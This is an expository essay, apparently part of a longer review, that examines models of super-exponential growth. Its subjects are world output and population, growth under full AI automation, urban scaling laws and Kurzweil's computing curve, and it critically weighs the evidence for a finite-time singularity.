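Hanson (2000) models the same history as a few abrupt changes in growth rate. He fits two million years of world output with successive eras of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Growth within each era has p = 1, so the model gives no date at which output becomes infinite. Output took 19 years to double after 2000, much longer than 6.3 years, so the 6.3-year figure is best read as the doubling time toward which growth in the fitted industrial era was still accelerating.

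Growth that speeds up in steps could still produce an explosion of another sort. Growth became 246 times faster at the first change and 144 times faster at the second. A third change of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, thought historical trends pointed to a faster mode in roughly 150 years. Two earlier changes are very little to extrapolate from, and the fit doesn't explain what would cause the next one.

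Kremer's average growth rates fall between the two readings. They imply a doubling time of about 1,900 years from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and about 950 years from then to 1600. A single farming era with a doubling time of 909 years fits the second figure but not the first. The hyperbola correctly shows the doubling time falling, but it falls too quickly.

The data may not be able to settle this. DeLong (1998), whose figures Hanson used, had estimates of world income only from 1820 onward. For earlier centuries, DeLong inferred income from population growth, using a relation that seems to hold between about 1850 and 1950, so much of his early output series is derived from population data. The population data are also rough. Roodman quotes their main compilers, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates for 10,000 BC in *A world population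 growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) range from 1 million to 10 million people.

Kremer defends the ancient data by arguing that early growth was so slow that even a large proportional error in it is tiny in absolute terms. This supports the broad claim that growth sped up. Whether there were 1 million or 10 million people in 10,000 BC, average growth over the next ten thousand years was between 0.028% and 0.051% a year, slower than the 0.073% that followed. But the errors matter a great deal when judging whether growth rose smoothly or in steps, because that depends on how it changed within those ten thousand years. Ben Garfinkel, who has written on whether economic history points toward a singularity, has similar doubts about the ancient data.

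### When resources run down

Roodman also asked what kind of economy would produce such a curve. He treated output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology, and let people invest in all four. Suppose each stock starts at 1 and output is 1 a year. Over a generation, investment doubles every stock. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Investment is now four times as large and adds 4 to each stock, taking it from 2 to 6. Output rises to 36, then to 1,764 a generation later.

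The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosion because its technology and labour grow at constant rates that investment does not affect, and those rates limit the growth of everything else. Roodman points out that the model's constant growth results from this assumption. The explosion returns once richer societies can spend more on research.

He then added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and the economy uses up. While the economy is small, the stock of resources slowly grows, which brings the explosion forward by a thousand years. But the booming economy then uses up resources much faster than they recover, and output collapses almost as quickly as it rose. Roodman does not offer this as a forecast, because his equations keep the rate of damage per unit of output constant, while real people might switch to cleaner energy or repair the damage.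 The run shows that output in a model can accelerate through all of recorded history without ever reaching infinity.

The political scientist Rein Taagepera had built a model with several such endings in 1979. Larger populations develop technology faster, and technology raises both the growth rate and the number of people the Earth can support, but production consumes nonrenewable resources. As Sandberg explains, growth is hyperbolic at first and then depends on which threshold comes first:

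- If resources run short, population levels off and probably declines later.
- If recycling takes hold while resources remain and the population is still small, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets one of the other two limits.
- If the population becomes so large that extra people no longer speed up technology, while resources last, growth becomes doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. It is still super-exponential, but it has no date of infinity.

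The model avoids an infinity in every case, though the change from one pattern to another can be very sudden. It does not predict which threshold the real world will reach first, and Taagepera's later work shows how hard it is to work this out from a curve. His best fit to population between 400 and 1900 reaches infinity in 1980. He thinks earlier estimates of the date were too late because they included data from after 1900, when population had already begun to depart from the curve. A modified version that levels off at 10.2 billion fits the years since 400 well, but its estimate for 10,000 BC is 13 times too high.

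### How the loop broke

Kremer's paper already explains why population growth slowed in the twentieth century, and the cause was none of those thresholds. His simple equation assumes that population adjusts at once to new technology, but people can raise only so many children. As technology improves faster, population falls behind and income per head begins to rise. At first, higher income means more surviving children. Past some level it means fewer, and population growth declines while technology is still improving.

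The future growth of technology depends on φ. If φ is 1, a large, constant population keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is below 1, technology can keep growing at a steady percentage only while the number of researchers grows too. Kremer calculates that φ = 0.4 would fit both the long record and modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population. If population then stopped growing, technology growth would fall from 2% to 1% over about 80 years under the same equation, so growth would be slower than exponential and there would be no singularity.

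Alexander (2019), in *1960*, tells this story as that of a singularity which people cancelled without noticing. More people had produced more technology, and technology had produced more people, until the second half of the loop stopped working. Industrial machinery made up for some of the lost growth in numbers, but it could not turn wealth into researchers. Alexander suggests that AI might do so. (He credits most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, in the introduction on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019).)

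This account also explains why growth in rich countries has been so steady. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research and give no reason to expect growth to have sped up since 1880. The same models give super-exponential growth if more output leads to more people. The steady record is therefore consistent with expecting growth to accelerate if something restores the link from output to population.

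### Labour that people can build

If an AI system could do everything a worker does, companies could manufacture labour. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have studied growth under this kind of automation, as have Davidson (2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023). The core of the argument can be written in two equations.

Suppose first that the number of workers is fixed and that output varies with the number of machines to the power 1/3. Doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, so investment alone soon runs into diminishing returns. Now suppose that AI can do all the work. Let x be the combined stock of machines and AI workers. Doubling x doubles output, and if people reinvest a share s of it, then

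dx/dt = s·A·x

With technology unchanged, p is already 1, and it rises above 1 if some of the AI workers do research. In the pessimistic case of φ = 0, each researcher adds to technology only at a fixed rate, so dA/dt = c·x. Dividing this by the first equation gives dA/dx = c/(s·A), so A rises with the square root of x. The growth rate dx/dt is then proportional to x^1.5, which makes growth hyperbolic. If ideas get harder to find even faster, with φ = −1, p is still 1.33. In this simple economy p stays above 1 however low φ is, though it can be so close to 1 that the singularity is centuries away.

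A fixed input such as land lowers p only slightly. If the exponent on land is 0.1 and the exponent on x is 0.9, p drops from 1.5 to 1.45. So the fact that AI cannot make more land does not by itself defeat the argument.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. First, AI must replace people in every task, including physical work and research, because any tasks left to people would become the new bottleneck. Second, the exponents on land and x must stay constant as x grows, which assumes that machines can always substitute for land to the same degree.

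### Elasticity of substitution and Nordhaus's tests

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages and firms respond by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. The table shows how the elasticity affects the growth of output in an economy that starts with one worker and one unit of computing, which carry equal weight and together produce one unit of output. Computing then becomes abundant while the number of workers stays at one.

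| Elasticity | 100 units of computing | 10,000 units of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot rise above 2, however much computing is added. If the elasticity is 2, output eventually rises almost in proportion to computing and depends little on the worker.

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) centres on this number. People need food and other goods as well as information, and production needs labour, energy and materials. Rapid progress in computing speeds up growth across the whole economy if information can easily replace these things; otherwise, even very rapid progress eventually makes no difference to growth.

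In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, the technology of information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth seems to change little for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Capital takes nearly all the income, yet wages are rising by 200% a year in year 80 because labour receives a small share of an enormous output. Nordhaus counts growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity, but output in his equations never becomes infinite at a finite date. Technology improves at the same rate however rich the economy gets, so the growth rate rises exponentially but stays finite.

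Growth also depends on how consumers spend. If people treat cheap information goods as poor substitutes for other things, they spend a rising share of their money in sectors that improve slowly, and total growth tends toward the pace of those sectors. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, Nordhaus found that the goods with the fastest-falling prices took a slightly shrinking share of spending. This shift has slowed growth, but only by about 0.1% a year.

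He then applied six tests to production in the United States.

| What an approaching singularity should show | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, hard to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, 80% around 2100 |
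| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Slow decline since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly in intellectual property | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the computer industry | No broad rise | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The version he published in 2021 gave much the same answer, with two of seven tests positive and both pointing a century or more ahead, according to participants in *Are we approaching the singularity?*

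The tests are good evidence that no economic explosion was under way by about 2015, when most of the data end, but weaker evidence about when one might start. Nordhaus gets dates a century or more away by extending present trends at a constant pace. In his own simulation, however, the growth rate stays modest for decades and then climbs steeply, so an economy thirty years from the singularity could fail most of these tests. The data also come from an economy in which computers assisted workers, so the results cannot show how easily a machine could replace workers altogether. Nordhaus makes a similar distinction, noting that going from two pilots to one doubles productivity per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite.

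### Energy and waste heat

Even an economy that could build its own workers would need power to run them. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, 8,500 times as much. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 400 years. At 30% a year, a rate writers on explosive growth often consider, it would take about 34 years.

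Heat becomes a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If nuclear plants released heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight, they would warm the surface by about 1°C, not counting feedbacks such as melting ice. Energy use would have to grow 85-fold to release that much heat, which would take about 195 years at 2.3% a year and 17 years at 30%. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the light they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway, but the sunlight reaching the ground limits how much energy they can supply.

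A hyperbolic curve reaches these limits very late. If energy use rose in proportion to output, a smooth version of Roodman's curve starting in 2019 would reach the heat limit a little more than two years before its 2047 singularity, and the sunlight limit only about two months before. Energy limits therefore rule out infinite output but not an 85-fold rise, which would be the largest economic change in history.

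Output can grow without a matching rise in energy use, because it measures what people will pay for, and a better design can be worth more without using more power. Sandberg argues that growth in knowledge, culture or value is less tightly bound to resources than growth in material goods. Nordhaus makes the same argument using computing, where the energy needed for each operation has fallen enormously, and says that other inputs could in theory shrink as fast as production grows.

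That would have to happen across the whole economy. For output to grow by 30% a year on a constant supply of energy, the energy used per dollar of output must fall by 23% every year. Computing has improved at such rates for decades, but a person needs about the same number of calories however rich the world becomes, and melting steel takes a minimum amount of energy. If people will not accept more information in place of food, houses and travel, those goods will take a growing share of spending, and total growth will slow to the rate at which their output grows. Nordhaus's figures on American consumption offer some evidence for this, since the goods whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share of spending.

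## Cities: growth that needs ever faster innovation

Kremer's feedback between people and ideas covered the whole world's population. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, looked for a similar feedback within single cities. They concluded that a growing city heads toward a finite-time singularity but will run short of resources before reaching it, and can avoid collapse only through major innovations that arrive faster and faster.

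### How output and roads vary with city size

The data cover cities in the United States, Europe and China. As far as possible, the authors treated a city as a labour market, made up of a centre and the surrounding areas that send it many commuters. For each quantity Y, such as wages or road surface, they compared cities of different population N at about the same date and fitted a power law:

Y = Y₀·N^β

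Y₀ is a constant, and β is the scaling exponent. If β is 1.15, a city twice as large produces 2^1.15 ≈ 2.22 times as much, or 11% more per person. A city ten times as large produces 41% more per person.

| Quantity | β (95% range) | Change per person when a city is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | +21% |
| Output, EU | 1.26 (1.09–1.46) | +20% |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | +12% |
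| Output, China | 1.15 (1.06–1.23) | +11% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | +9% |
| Household electricity, Germany | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) | none |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | −11% |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | −15% |

Bettencourt and colleagues sort the quantities into three classes. Individual needs such as housing and household water have exponents near 1. Infrastructure has exponents around 0.8, because people in a large city share roads and cables. Quantities that depend on social interaction, including wages, inventions, crime and AIDS cases, have exponents between about 1.1 and 1.3. Walking speed also rises with population, to the power 0.09, so people in a city twice as large walk about 6% faster.

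In their supporting information, Bettencourt and colleagues give a rough argument for the size of the exponents above 1. Suppose output is proportional to the number of productive contacts between people. If everyone knew everyone else, contacts would rise with the square of population and β would be 2, but people don't have time for that many contacts. The paper assumes that each person in the largest city has 10 to 100 times as many productive contacts as a person in the smallest, and that the largest city has ten million times as many people. This puts β between 1.14 and 1.28. But that population ratio is unrealistic, since it means that if the largest city has 20 million people, the smallest has two. With a more realistic ratio of 1,000, the same assumption about contacts would give exponents of 1.33 to 1.67, well above most of the measured ones.

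### A budget for growth

The growth equation comes from a simple budget. Maintaining each resident costs R a year, and adding a new one costs E. If a city spends everything it produces on these two things, then

Y = R·N + E·dN/dt

Replacing Y with Y₀·N^β and dividing by E gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

This is the general growth equation with p = β, minus a term for upkeep. The outcome depends on whether output per person, Y₀·N^(β−1), exceeds upkeep per person, R.

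When β is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows until it only just covers upkeep, and the population levels off at (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−β)) people. Animals grow this way, and the same equation fits their growth well. When β is exactly 1, output per person is the same at any city size, so the population grows exponentially at the rate (Y₀ − R)/E.

When β is above 1, output per person rises with population, and the outcome depends on where the city starts. There is a threshold population

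N* = (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1))

at which output exactly covers upkeep. A city below N* cannot maintain itself and shrinks toward nothing. A city above it has a surplus, which pays for more people, who produce a larger surplus per person, and the population reaches infinity at a finite date. (One passage of the published article prints this condition backwards, but the supporting information has it right.) The time left is

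time left = −E/((β−1)·R) · ln(1 − (N*/N)^(β−1))

E/R is a length of time, which Bettencourt and colleagues interpret as the years an average person takes to become productive, roughly 20.

They estimate that a city of one million has about 50 years left. That figure requires a β of about 1.1 and an approximation that in effect sets the minimum population a city needs to support itself at one person. The full formula gives 58 years with that minimum, but 199 years if the minimum is 10,000 people. The estimate of "a few decades" therefore depends heavily on a threshold that nobody has measured.

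### Successive cycles of innovation

Bettencourt and colleagues do not expect any city to reach the singularity, because the resources for growth are limited. If nothing else changes, they argue, the city will stagnate and then collapse. It can avoid this only through a major innovation that resets the conditions and starts a new cycle of growth from the current population. The new cycle also leads toward a singularity, so the city will need another innovation, after a shorter interval than before.

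To see why, take a city with β = 1.15, an E/R of 20 years and a threshold of 100,000 people. Suppose each innovation provides enough resources for the population to quadruple.

| Population at start of cycle | Growth rate at start | Time left to singularity | Time until the next innovation is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.1% a year | 164 years | 50 years |
| 4 million | 3.7% a year | 114 years | 30 years |
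| 16 million | 5.7% a year | 84 years | 20 years |

The city has 50 years to find its next innovation in the first cycle, but only 30 in the second. A city of 4 million produces more per person than a city of 1 million and has a larger surplus to spend on growth, so it quadruples sooner. If the city kept growing this way, it would need infinitely many innovations within 164 years, which is impossible if each one takes some minimum time to develop.

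In the same example, an innovation that only lets growth continue does not postpone the singularity. After the first cycle, 50 years have passed and the singularity is 114 years away, so it is still due 164 years after the start. If the innovation also raised output by 10%, the singularity would be 99 years away instead of 114. To delay the singularity, something has to slow the city's growth, such as a pause between cycles or a rise in the cost of adding people. As Sandberg notes, repeated innovation can put off a collapse, but average growth is still super-exponential and ends in a finite-time singularity.

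Bettencourt and colleagues use New York's population from 1780 to 2004 as evidence for the cycles. The city's growth rate rose in several bursts, separated by brief slowdowns, and the bursts became shorter. Their formula fits the timing well with β = 1.09. The fit is suggestive, but it covers only a few bursts in one city, and an exponent of 1.09 implies only mild acceleration. Well above the threshold, a city ten times as large would have about 19% less time between innovations.

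### Where the collapse comes from

Bettencourt and colleagues think their conclusions very likely also apply to companies. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* uses the city model to propose an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilisations. So it matters beyond cities whether the collapse follows from the equation.

The equation does not show a growing city running out of resources and collapsing. It contains no stock of resources that a city can use up, and Y₀, R and E are constants, so a city that starts above the threshold only moves further above it. The solution that ends in collapse describes a city that starts below the threshold. The paper connects runaway growth to collapse only in its prose. Taagepera's model of world population, by contrast, has an explicit term for depletion.

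A growing city would start to shrink only if output fell or upkeep rose enough to push the threshold above its population. In the example above, that would take a 29% fall in output for the city of 1 million and a 53% fall for the city of 16 million. According to the equation, larger cities are safer because they have a larger surplus over upkeep. They could still be in more danger if they used up resources much faster, which this equation does not model.

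The supporting information includes a more general version, in which total upkeep is R·N^γ. This version also leaves out depletion, but it can remove the singularity. If γ is above both 1 and β, upkeep eventually catches up with output, and the population settles at a ceiling without a crisis. The paper's data make this possibility hard to dismiss. Serious crimes in American cities rise slightly faster with population than wages do, and housing costs rise at about the same rate as average wealth. If total upkeep grows with population as crime and housing costs do, the main argument is wrong to assume that upkeep per person is constant.

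### Power laws with quickening oscillations

Johansen and Sornette had already predicted an end to accelerating growth, though their argument starts from data rather than a budget. They fitted world population to a power law of the time left until a singularity, then added a wave:

N = A + B·τ^z + C·τ^z·cos(ω·ln τ + φ)

τ is the time left, and the other letters are constants. Because the wave depends on the logarithm of τ, each swing is shorter than the last. In the best fit, the time left falls by a factor of about 2.7 from one peak to the next. Such waves appear in materials as they crack under stress and, according to the authors, in stock markets before a crash.

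Adding the wave cut the typical error of the fit by about three quarters and moved the estimated date from 2078 to 2056. But the formula has seven constants and was fitted to fewer than twenty population estimates, so a closer fit is not surprising.

Johansen and Sornette tested the date by leaving out some of the data. The singularity fell in 2034 with data up to 1970, in 2043 with data up to 1980 or 1990, and in 2062 with data up to October 1999. They set aside the 1970 result as a discrepancy and gave the date as 2052, plus or minus ten years. But the predicted singularity was 64 years away in 1970 and still 62 years away in 1999. One would expect the date to keep receding like this if the acceleration had already ended.

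The economic data only loosely constrain the date. For world output, the paper tried dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three fitted reasonably well. For the Dow Jones index of American share prices, it fitted a more elaborate formula to monthly figures since 1790. The best fit gave 2053, but fits with 2046 and 2067 were almost as good, and two others that met the paper's criteria gave 2007 and 2009. The best fit also implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The paper advised readers to take this forecast with "a 'hand-full of salt'". The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

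Johansen and Sornette interpreted the date as a change of regime. They suggested it could bring a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or the settlement of other planets, with a new singularity centuries later. They argued that the slowdown in population growth after 1970 was compatible with this, since friction and finite size smooth out singularities in nature. The argument is reasonable for a spinning coin, which speeds up until friction suddenly stops it, but it makes the population theory difficult to test, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown would count in its favour.

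Unlike Bettencourt and colleagues, they think no new technology of the familiar kind can prevent the change of regime, because innovation helps drive growth toward the singularity. The worked example supports this, since innovations that sustained or increased the city's growth never postponed the singularity. Their case for a date around 2052 is much weaker.

### Is the exponent really above 1?

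The city equation produces a singularity only if β is above 1, and several researchers doubt that it is, partly because nobody knows exactly where a city ends. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added districts that sent enough commuters to the resulting city, and varied both thresholds.

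Most quantities, including total income, rose roughly in proportion to population wherever Arcaute and colleagues drew the city boundaries. Bettencourt and colleagues would expect an exponent above 1 for income. The exponent for patents varied with the boundaries and the minimum city size. It was above 1 when Arcaute and colleagues included cities of more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 they could not rule out an exponent of 1. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, and Cambridge had far more than its size would suggest.

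How researchers draw city boundaries can change an exponent. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, a study of the United States, finds that including a city's thinly populated outskirts often moves exponents that were below 1 closer to 1. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) reports that some quantities change class when cities are defined by where people commute instead of by where buildings stand. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) points out that the exact exponent may not matter much, but whether it is above or below 1 does.

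The estimated exponent also depends on the statistical method. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of Y and N, which assumes that cities of every size scatter around the line by similar percentages. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) tried five models of the scatter on 15 data sets. For British income the exponent was 0.97 with some models and 1.07 with another, and for AIDS cases in Brazil it ranged from 0.61 to 1.13. American output was more consistent, with exponents between 1.11 and 1.14 and strong evidence against simple proportion in all five models, but none of the five reproduced the scatter in the American data well enough to pass the paper's test. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) argues that a proportional line also fits American output well, and that researchers should prefer it because it is simpler.

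Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) reply in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* that a large body of evidence shows cities becoming different as they grow, not just bigger. They also discuss which units count as cities. Defining cities by commuting is a sensible answer to some of the criticism, but Arcaute and colleagues also tried commuting areas like the American ones in their study of England and Wales, and still found mostly proportional growth. They suggest that London may be the reason, because it dominates its country and competes with other world cities. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) raises a related objection, that the power law does not account for relationships between cities.

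A more basic difficulty is that the 2007 exponents come from comparing different cities at one time, whereas the growth equation describes one city over time. If productive people tend to move to large cities, those cities will have higher incomes per person even if growth itself does not raise a city's income per person. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, shows that if each city may have its own constant Y₀, data from a single date cannot distinguish between any two exponents, and so cannot show that β differs from 1.

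Kirkley then followed 381 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2019. The exponent for income was 1.071, with an error of 0.018, when he compared different cities. When he compared each city with itself at different times, it was 1.013, with an error of 0.040. For the example city growing at 2.1% a year, lowering β from 1.15 to 1.071 would delay the singularity from 164 years to about 350, and lowering it to 1.013 would delay it to about 1,900. If β is 1 or less, which is within the error of Kirkley's second estimate, there is no singularity.

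This is probably the most damaging result for the city singularity, but Kirkley's method assumes that a city's income does not affect how fast its population grows, while the growth equation assumes that it does. If high incomes attract migrants, his estimate could be inaccurate.

Population figures are a more direct test. If β is above 1, larger cities should grow by a higher percentage each year than smaller ones, other things being equal. *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Dirk Helbing from the 2007 study, examined cities worldwide from 1975 to 2025 and American cities from 1850 to 2020. Large cities grew fastest while a country was beginning to urbanise, but cities of all sizes grew at similar rates later on. One possible explanation is that cities grow partly by drawing people from the countryside, and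 eventually fewer people are left there to move. The budget equation doesn't include this limit, since it assumes a city can always add another person at the same cost E.

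## Computing power: Kurzweil's curve and the physics that bounds it

World population and, apparently, large cities stopped accelerating when the supply of extra people shrank. Computing power depends much less directly on births and migration, and it has grown faster and for longer than almost anything else people measure. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil based the best-known case for a singularity on this growth. He uses "singularity" in the sense of accelerating change, and his curve rises faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite.

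### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that each stage of biological evolution produces better tools for the next, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. Technology has a second feedback, because people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful. He applies this law to everything from the first cells to the World Wide Web, but his best numbers are for computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

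No single technology sustained this growth, because each one follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. By Kurzweil's count, computing went through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before the integrated circuit. He expected the integrated circuit's growth to end by 2019, when its smallest features would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to take over.

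Suppose each technology levels off at 1,000 times the performance per dollar of the one before. If each takes 20 years, performance per dollar doubles about every two years over the whole sequence, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each takes less time than the last, growth is super-exponential. If no successor arrives, growth stops when the last technology levels off. The law therefore depends on new technologies continuing to arrive, and the evidence that they will is that successors have arrived four times before.

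### From two equations to a double exponential

The mathematics is clearest in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is computing power per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster:

V = c₁·W and dW/dt = c₂·V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W. The growth exponent p is 1, so this is plain exponential growth, as in Moore's law.

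To get the acceleration he saw in the data, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially, N = c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N·V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The growth rate of W is everything in front of W on the right, and it rises exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t))

with an exponential inside an exponential. However large t is, the inner exponential is a finite number, so W is finite too and the curve has no finite-time singularity. (The 2001 essay gives a different solution, in which the logarithm of V grows only with the square of time. That is super-exponential but not a double exponential.)

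In the appendix, Kurzweil considers growth exponents above 1, which would bring a finite-time singularity, but he rejects them because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the data fit a double exponential. Sandberg objects that the model avoids infinity only by assuming that spending on computing, N, grows independently of W. If better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy spends more on computing, then N should depend on W. If N is proportional to W^a, the exponent p becomes 1 + a, which is above 1 for any positive a.

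Kurzweil also derives double-exponential growth from networks. Doubling the number of people on the Internet makes it more useful to each of them, but not twice as useful. He assumes that the value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, and gets dW/dt = W + W·ln W. The relative growth rate is then 1 + ln W, which rises too slowly for W to reach infinity in finite time. Sandberg reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to produce such a singularity.

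### Why 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two most famous dates. He expects AI to match people at every task by 2029, and people to have merged with AI and become a billion times more intelligent by 2045. He calls the second event the Singularity. He keeps both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Since the curve has no infinity, nothing in the mathematics selects 2045. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century computers gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

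S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve, the growth rate doubles only about every 57 years. Performance per dollar should double every 10.5 months in 2026 and every 8.3 months in 2045, so 2045 looks much like the years around it.

A date for the Singularity has to come from a threshold. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or 10²⁶ for ten billion people. If spending on computing stays at his estimate of about a trillion dollars a year, the computers people buy in one year will have a million times the capacity of all human brains in 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2055. A threshold of a billion is no more natural than the other two. Kurzweil acknowledges that from a mathematical perspective "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the change will only look like one to people of limited intelligence.

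Because Kurzweil's curve is so steep, even a large increase in the computing power needed to match a brain delays his dates only modestly. He mentions that simulating every detail of a brain's connections might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, 1,000 times his main estimate. That higher figure delays the first $1,000 computer to match a brain by less than nine years, from 2023 to about 2031. The dates depend much more on whether computing keeps following the curve.

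### Computing since 2005

Computing power per dollar has since fallen below Kurzweil's curve. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that Nvidia's H100, then one of the best AI chips, sold for $30,000 in August 2023. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.3×10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil's curve required 10¹⁶ that year, 300 times as much, and had reached the H100's level in 2015. Part of the gap is Nvidia's profit. Less precise operations on 4-bit numbers might also count, but even allowing 16 times as many of those, the chip falls short by a factor of about 20.

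The growth rate is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on what counts as a calculation. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's curve requires growth of about 120% a year. Energy efficiency is also improving more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that it doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since. Growth is still exponential, but it no longer shows the acceleration that distinguishes Kurzweil's law from Moore's law.

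His own equations make this harder to explain. In the model, the growth rate of V is c₁c₂·N, so it should rise in proportion to spending. By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, spending must be rising by about 68% a year, and the growth rate of V should be rising just as fast. Three years of uneven data can't settle the matter, but the most likely explanation is that each further improvement takes more research than the last. Sandberg mentions an old rule of this kind, Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of investment in research.

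### The same milestones as a single S-curve

Kurzweil has a second body of evidence, the great turning points in the history of life and technology. He finds that the time between such turning points has shrunk from billions of years to a few years, and that the rate of progress now doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (The figure counts each decade at the speed it reaches by its end. With smooth doubling, the total is about 14,800.)

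The forecaster Theodore Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of list. According to Sandberg, Modis collected turning points from several sources and assumed that the sooner one turning point was followed by the next, the more it had increased complexity. Total complexity best fitted a single large S-curve with the present near its midpoint, which would mean that change is now about as fast as it will ever be and will slow from here. Kurzweil replotted Modis's data and saw continuing acceleration. Modis replied in 2006, criticizing Kurzweil's method, questioning whether the data were independent and challenging the assumption that technology accelerates.

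It is hard to tell an exponential from the first half of an S-curve even with careful measurements, and here somebody also has to choose the events. Sandberg points out that people know more about recent times and find recent events more dramatic. Suppose a historian picks one turning point from the last 10 years, one from the last 100, one from the last 1,000 and so on. The gaps will shrink toward the present at a regular rate whatever actually happened, and a historian who did the same in 1900 would have found progress converging on 1900. One such series, Gerald Hawkins's "mindsteps", converges on 2053 and is based on five events.

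This undermines Modis's curve as much as Kurzweil's. Neither is good evidence about the coming century. The record of computing deserves much more weight, because people at least agree on what a calculation costs.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, argued for an S-curve without relying on milestones. He said that growth which looks exponential must eventually level off, because the number of particles people can reach limits how much information they can process. He added that computers have taken over particular operations one at a time, such as arithmetic, accounting and typesetting, and that the rapid growth was in those operations, not in intelligence in general. Kurzweil accepts the first point for the very long run and a weaker form of the second, since he says that hardware alone will not produce intelligence. They therefore disagree about the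 curve mostly over how far away the ceiling is, for which there are several estimates based on physics.

### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = k_B·T·ln 2

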